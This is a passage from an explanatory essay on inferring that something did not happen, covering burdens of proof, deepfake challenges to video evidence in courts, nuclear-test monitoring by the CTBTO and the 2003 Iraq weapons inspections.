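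The experiment would also need a group that reads the report of the real fire without seeing any footage. People who decide that the footage is fake should be about as likely as that group to believe there was a fire. If they are less likely, they have treated a supposed fake as evidence that there was no fire.

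## How do courts and inspectors decide that something did not happen?

A judge has to decide a case even if the evidence doesn't establish what happened, so courts have rules about who has to prove what. Inspectors who monitor arms treaties try to work out beforehand what their instruments would detect, so that they know how much it means to find nothing.

### The devil's proof

Because of the burden of proof, most parties don't have to prove that something did not happen. In a criminal trial, the prosecution has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and the defendant doesn't have to prove that no crime took place. In most civil cases, claimants have to show that their account is more likely true than not.

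A court can reject an allegation without finding it false. A railway wins whether the judge thinks there is a 40 percent chance or a 1 percent chance that its negligence injured a passenger, so someone who hears only the result can't tell how likely the judge thought it was.

Lawyers call an impossible burden of proof a *probatio diabolica*, or devil's proof. The idea is that evidence might show that the devil exists, but no evidence could show that he doesn't. A government that had to prove that no massacre ever took place in a large province would face a nearly impossible burden.

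A positive claim can be just as hard to prove if the other side holds the evidence. Suppose a company patents a way of making a product, and a rival starts selling the same product. The patent holder must prove that the rival used the patented method, but can't see inside the rival's factory. A court can reverse the burden and make the rival show that it used another method. This is fair here because the rival knows how it makes the product and can show the court. Alternatively, the court can allow discovery, which gives the patent holder a right to the rival's records.

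### When a party doesn't produce the evidence

Courts may also draw an adverse inference, assuming that evidence a party destroyed or failed to produce would have hurt its case. This is an argument from silence about one party's records, and its strength depends on how likely the party was to have the evidence and produce it.

Suppose a prison says that a prisoner walked out alive in March, while his family says he died inside. The gate has a camera. If he left, there is a 90 percent chance that the prison could produce the footage, and if he didn't, no genuine footage exists (the figures are invented). The prison is therefore 10 times as likely to fail to produce footage if he never left. If it does fail, a judge who started at even odds should be 91 percent sure that he never left. But if the prison erases all its footage after 30 days and the family first asked in June, it would have nothing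 to produce either way, so the judge learns nothing from the missing footage.

Synthetic media weakens this reasoning. If a lying prison would produce a convincing fake half the time, it is only five times as likely to fail to produce footage when the prisoner never left as when he did. Footage used to be nearly conclusive evidence that he left, but under this assumption the prison is only 1.8 times as likely to produce it when he left as when he didn't.

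The law limits such inferences. In the United States, a jury can't hold a criminal defendant's silence against them. Since 1994, a jury in England sometimes can, if the defendant relies on something they didn't mention when the police questioned them. American civil courts also use adverse inference as a punishment, for example by telling a jury to assume that deliberately destroyed emails were damaging. This assumption may go further than the missing emails justify, but it gives companies a reason to keep their records.

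### Real recordings and fabricated ones in court

In *State v. Amyda*, which the Iowa Supreme Court decided in October 2026, a woman had received a video of someone sexually abusing her while she was asleep. She recognised her bedroom, clothes and body, and the tattoo on the defendant's hand. Police never found the device that recorded it. The defence argued that AI could have produced the video and pointed to well-known deepfakes, but offered no evidence that anyone had manipulated this recording. As the lawyer Evan Brown (2026) explains in *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed*, the court held that the woman's testimony was enough for a jury to consider the video.

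A forger with photographs of the room and the tattoo could have included both, just as the fake video of Evin prison included the right missing tiles, so the woman's recognition doesn't rule out every kind of fake. But a defendant who believes that somebody faked the evidence can at least say who had the photographs or a motive, and this defendant's lawyer suggested only that such fakes are possible.

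In *R. v. Medow* (2025), an Ontario court accepted that deepfakes exist and are improving, but rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage. The case appears in guidance that the Canadian Judicial Council released for judges (Mach, 2026, *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines*). Canadian lawyer Kyla Lee writes in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (2026) that the guidance tells judges to distinguish challenges to the file from challenges to what it shows. Storage logs can show that nobody changed a file after saving it, but not that its content was real to begin with. Judges should also notice when a witness says only that someone else sent them a video, because that witness can't vouch for what it shows.

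American judges can stop lawyers from suggesting without any basis that evidence is fake. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which recommends changes to the rules of the US federal courts, cites two examples. In 2019 an appeals court upheld a judge's refusal to let a defendant demonstrate how easily people can fake text messages, because nothing connected the demonstration to the messages in his case. In 2021 a federal court in New York overturned a judgment for a defendant whose lawyer had told the jury, without any basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured". On social media, a politician can make the same claim about a genuine video and benefit from the doubt it creates, an advantage known as the liar's dividend.

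Courts also receive fabricated recordings. In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a California court found that videos submitted as evidence appeared to be AI-generated. Lee reports that the court imposed terminating sanctions, which end a party's case.

*Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a more worrying case in Texas, where a confidential informant gave the government fabricated recordings and a person then faced federal charges over something that never happened. The government later had the case dismissed without explaining why on the public docket, and the truth came out in open court only when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. Nobody has established whether the informant used AI, and nothing in the public record suggests that a forensic examination showed the recordings were fake.

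When the alleged crime is making a deepfake, the burden moves to the side claiming that the content is fake. *New Hampshire deepfake acquittal highlights evidentiary gap* (Sandle, 2026) describes the state's first such prosecution, in which a jury acquitted an influencer. Sandle takes the case as a sign of how hard it is to prove that AI made something. The verdict alone doesn't show whether the jurors doubted that AI was used or doubted some other part of the case, and it doesn't show that the content was authentic.

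### Should the rules change?

Under Rule 901 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a party offering a recording only has to give the court enough evidence for a reasonable juror to find it genuine. Testimony from a witness who knows what the recording shows is usually enough.

The Advisory Committee has drafted an addition, Rule 901(c), for recordings and other items that someone says generative AI has fabricated. It has two steps:

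1. The challenger must present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that AI fabricated all or part of the item.
2. If the challenger does so, the party offering the item must persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic.

Someone who merely says "that's a deepfake" would fail at the first step, as the defendant in Iowa would have under a similar rule. But if he had passed it, the woman's testimony might not have been enough at the second. The draft's explanatory note says that a witness's knowledge will not ordinarily meet the higher standard, because a good fake can fool the witness too. This makes sense for someone identifying a voice on a recording, but the standard could be very hard on a victim who has no other evidence. Much would therefore depend on how readily judges let challengers past the first step.

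Brinsa reports that Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts the committee's proposals, has suggested eight kinds of evidence that could support a challenge to a recording. They include inconsistent timestamps, gaps in the record of who handled the file, and independent evidence that contradicts the recording. At most two of the eight involve something a person could see or hear in the recording.

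In May 2026 the committee decided not to propose the new rule yet, partly because courts had rarely faced the problem. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports that only 15 of 931 judges surveyed had dealt with a deepfake challenge, and most of those 15 had seen just one.

The committee's reasoning is partly an argument from silence. Judges would usually notice if a lawyer called a recording a deepfake, so the January 2026 survey is good evidence that federal litigants had seldom done so by then. It is much weaker evidence that few fakes reach the courts, because a judge can't report a fake that nobody questioned. The committee learned of the Texas case only because one judge mentioned it in a survey response. The survey also left out state courts, and a state judge in Virginia has called family cases a hotbed for fabricated images.

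A second proposal, Rule 707, covers evidence that everyone agrees came from AI, such as a program's comparison of two works of art. Such output would have to meet the reliability standards that apply to experts if a party offers it without an expert witness. The committee published a draft for comment in August 2025. In May 2026 it revised the draft so that a party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system works, but it did not publish the new version for comment. The rule would presumably stop a lawyer from giving a jury a deepfake detector's score without explaining how often the detector is wrong.

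The committee heard from experts on deepfakes in Boston on 15 October. Shira Anderson of OpenAI told it she didn't believe a scientific method for detecting AI images would exist in the future. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are nevertheless "inching toward mothballing" the rulemaking. Neither rule is in force, so federal judges still use the existing rules.

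### "Synthetic doubt" at the International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries people for crimes such as genocide and war crimes, often using footage that strangers posted online. Dashti (2026), in *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof*, uses "synthetic doubt" to mean an objection that digital evidence may be AI-generated or altered. Some objections will be sincere and correct. But a commander who knows that a video is genuine can also gain from raising one, even if the judges eventually reject it. The objection can delay the trial, force the other side to pay for experts, and give supporters outside the courtroom a reason to dismiss the video.

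Requiring a full forensic examination of every video would reward this tactic. Ignoring objections until someone proves that a video is fake would be unfair to defendants who can't afford experts or get the original files. Dashti proposes a threshold between these extremes, and the table compares it with the American rules.

| Procedure | What the party offering the recording must first show | What the challenger must show | What happens next |
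| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule 901 today | Enough for a reasonable juror to find it genuine | No special threshold for deepfakes | The jury decides how far to believe it |
| Draft Rule 901(c) | The same | Enough for a reasonable person to find that AI fabricated it | The judge admits it only if it is more likely than not authentic |
| Dashti's proposal for the ICC | Where it came from and how people handled it, in more detail if it is important | A concrete reason to doubt this recording | Judges may order disclosure, hear experts, give it less weight or, rarely, exclude it |

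Under the Rome Statute, the court's founding treaty, an accused person must not bear "any onus of rebuttal". Dashti argues that the threshold respects this because a defendant only has to give a reason for a closer look, not prove that the video is fake. The court already requires defendants to give notice of an alibi without making them prove their innocence. If the defendant gives no good reason, the judges skip the extra review but still have to decide how much weight to give the video, and the prosecution still has to prove guilt.

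Prosecutors would have to keep original files, record how they obtained them and disclose any known AI editing. If prosecutors hold material that the defence needs to form an objection, the judges should consider ordering them to disclose it before rejecting the objection as too vague. Disclosure helps the patent holder in the same way. Prosecutors who call a defence video fake would have to give concrete reasons too.

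Dashti applies the proposal to the ICC's 2017 arrest warrant for Mahmoud Al-Werfalli, which relied on social media videos of alleged executions in Libya. A watermark from an AI generator would be enough for a review. It would not be enough to say that people can fake execution videos, or that these ones lack content credentials, which nobody could have expected in 2017. This application is hypothetical, because no ICC judges have yet ruled on a fully developed objection of this kind.

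The threshold may be easier to meet than Dashti intends. Dashti's proposed list of concrete reasons includes missing original files and unexplained compression, but most footage that has passed through messaging apps has both problems. If 95 percent of genuine war videos and 95 percent of fakes reach investigators without an original file, a missing original is not evidence either way (its likelihood ratio is 1). Capra's list for American judges includes similar items. Judges who accept these items alone would be reviewing nearly every video from a war.

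Investigators can prevent some of these disputes by following the Berkeley Protocol, guidance on open-source evidence that the United Nations human rights office and the University of California, Berkeley published in 2022. It is not legally binding. Investigators who follow it save the file with its web address and the surrounding page, note who collected it and when, compute a hash, and record everyone who handles it. They then assess the source, the content and the technical data, and look for corroboration.

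These habits also help with negative findings. When an investigator logs her searches, other people can see where she looked and found nothing, and can judge whether she would have found evidence there if the event had happened.

### Listening for nuclear explosions

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions. Its organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, runs a worldwide monitoring network with 307 certified facilities of a planned 337. Seismic stations detect waves in the ground, hydroacoustic stations detect sound in the oceans, and infrasound stations detect very low-pitched sound in the air. Radionuclide stations sample the air for radioactive material, which can show that an explosion was nuclear.

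An explosion of a given size in a given kind of rock produces seismic waves of a fairly predictable strength. Scientists also know how much background noise each station records, so they can estimate the smallest explosion that enough stations would detect. In a statement on 6 February, the CTBTO (2026) put this limit at roughly 500 tonnes of TNT, about 3 percent of the Hiroshima bomb. Its network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests, which supports the estimate.

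If the network would detect 99 percent of explosions above that limit (an invented figure), finding no sign of one divides the odds that it happened by 100. For a much smaller explosion that the network would detect only 10 percent of the time, the same result divides the odds by just 1.1. A statement that no nuclear explosion happened is therefore incomplete unless it gives a size.

The CTBTO issued its 6 February statement in response to an American accusation. PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* reports that Thomas DiNanno, a US under secretary of state, said China had set off a nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020 and hidden it by "decoupling", which means exploding the device in a large underground cavity to weaken the seismic waves. The CTBTO said its network had picked up nothing that looked like a nuclear test that day, and that later analysis had not changed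 this conclusion. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) published an interview in which its ambassador in Vienna cited the statement to refute the accusation.

On 17 February the CTBTO added that its network had recorded two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, at 9:18 UTC on the day in question. Both were far below the 500-tonne level, so the organisation could not assess their cause with confidence from this data alone. The two statements are compatible, because a network can record a tremor without identifying it as an explosion. But the first statement left out the tremors, and a reader could easily have taken it as proof that China had not tested anything.

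The United States was relying on the same signals. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* reports that Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, gave the event a magnitude of about 2.75. Seismologists often estimate the size of an explosion in hard rock with a formula like this one:

magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in thousands of tonnes)

A magnitude of 2.75 corresponds to about 5 tonnes, though the formula is less reliable for such small explosions. In a 1966 American experiment in a salt cavity, decoupling made an explosion look about 70 times smaller than it was. If it worked as well in China, an explosion of nearly 400 tonnes could have produced the signal. The American account is therefore physically possible, but small earthquakes can also produce faint tremors. The match is weaker evidence if officials chose the date by searching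 years of seismic records than if other intelligence had already pointed to it.

*Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, from the American think tank CSIS, searched several geological databases for independent evidence of the test and found no seismic events at the site on the alleged date. The nearest candidate was a magnitude 4.1 event about 200 kilometres away. The CTBTO later disclosed two small tremors in the region, which the databases had evidently missed, so the lack of a record in them was only weak evidence that no muffled explosion took place.

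The treaty provides ways to resolve such disputes, including on-site inspections, but only after it enters into force. Nine of the 44 countries that must ratify it first, including China, have not done so. A panel of experts stressed in a CTBTO (2019) statement that the ban covers explosions of any size. The network can therefore rule out large explosions but not every violation of the treaty.

### The inspectors in Iraq

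In November 2002, United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq to look for weapons of mass destruction. Hans Blix led the search for chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, and Mohamed ElBaradei's International Atomic Energy Agency looked for a nuclear programme. On 7 March 2003, ElBaradei told the Security Council that after three months of inspections, his inspectors had found no evidence or plausible indication that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme.

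His agency had also found that documents supposedly showing an Iraqi deal to buy uranium from Niger were forgeries. One letter dated October 2000 carried the signature of a foreign minister who had left office in 1989. As with the fake pictures of Maduro's capture, exposing the forgeries didn't settle the larger question, in this case whether Iraq had a nuclear programme. The inspections themselves were better evidence that it didn't.

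Blix was more cautious. Iraq could not account for large quantities of chemical and biological agents that it said it had destroyed. He told the Council in February that nobody should assume from this that the weapons existed, but that he could not rule it out either. The two men reached different conclusions partly because they were looking for different things. Making material for a nuclear bomb usually takes large, specialised facilities, while a stock of anthrax could fit in an ordinary building.

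The United States and Britain did not accept that Iraq had disarmed, and led an invasion on 20 March 2003. In 2004 the American-led Iraq Survey Group concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile and ended its nuclear programme in 1991. The inspectors' negative finding was largely correct, although Iraq still had some old chemical shells and had built missiles that exceeded the permitted range. Blix's team had found the missiles and begun destroying them.

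The philosopher Deborah Brown would place the burden of proof on those who alleged that Iraq had banned weapons, but the Security Council placed it on Iraq. This was understandable, because Iraq had hidden a biological weapons programme from earlier inspectors until 1995 and should have known what it had done with its own weapons. But Iraq had destroyed many of them in secret and kept poor records, so it could not easily prove that they were gone.

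Starting assumptions also mattered. Suppose the inspectors had a 70 percent chance (an invented figure) of finding a stockpile if there was one. When they found nothing, someone who initially thought a stockpile 50 percent likely should have lowered that to 23 percent, and someone who started at 90 percent should have lowered it to 73 percent. Someone who started at 90 percent but believed that Iraq could hide a stockpile from inspectors 95 percent of the time would have stayed at about 90 percent. Blix asked for months more, which could have raised the chance of finding a stockpile but would hardly have changed that last person's estimate.

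### Applying these methods to public events

News organisations and railways could copy some of the test-ban network's methods. Network Rail could work out in advance what its cameras and sensors on a bridge would detect, and how quickly. A controller who receives a picture of a collapse would then know whether normal readings rule out the collapse, or only damage above a certain size. A news agency could say that it would almost certainly hear of a bridge collapse in Lancaster within an hour, but might never hear of a killing in a particular valley. It could test such estimates against events that others later confirmed, much as the CTBTO was able to check its network against North Korea's nuclear tests.

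Using several kinds of sensor also helps, because a forger who fakes a video can't easily add a tremor to a seismic record. The test-ban network shares its data with the treaty's member states, so their own scientists can analyse it. Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reports that a station in Kazakhstan recorded the two tremors. American officials and the CTBTO disagreed about what the signals could prove, but both accepted that the station had recorded them. The people who called the New York Times photograph of crowds in Tehran a fabrication had no such agreed record to interpret, because they were analysing a screenshot.

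Human events are harder to monitor than explosions. Rock transmits seismic waves in much the same way whatever a government wants, but whether a massacre becomes known depends on who has a phone, who is afraid and who controls the roads. An estimate of coverage can also go out of date overnight, as it did when Planet stopped releasing images of Iran. Killings also have no equivalent of the 500-tonne limit, since the death of one prisoner may matter a great deal and leave hardly any trace outside the prison.

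A judge can order a party to hand over its records, punish it for destroying them, and require a lawyer who claims that evidence is fake to give a reason. The public has none of these powers. Readers can still draw an adverse inference from missing evidence, such as the Pentagon's unreleased findings on the Minab strike, but they have to allow for the chance that the Pentagon would have withheld favorable findings too.
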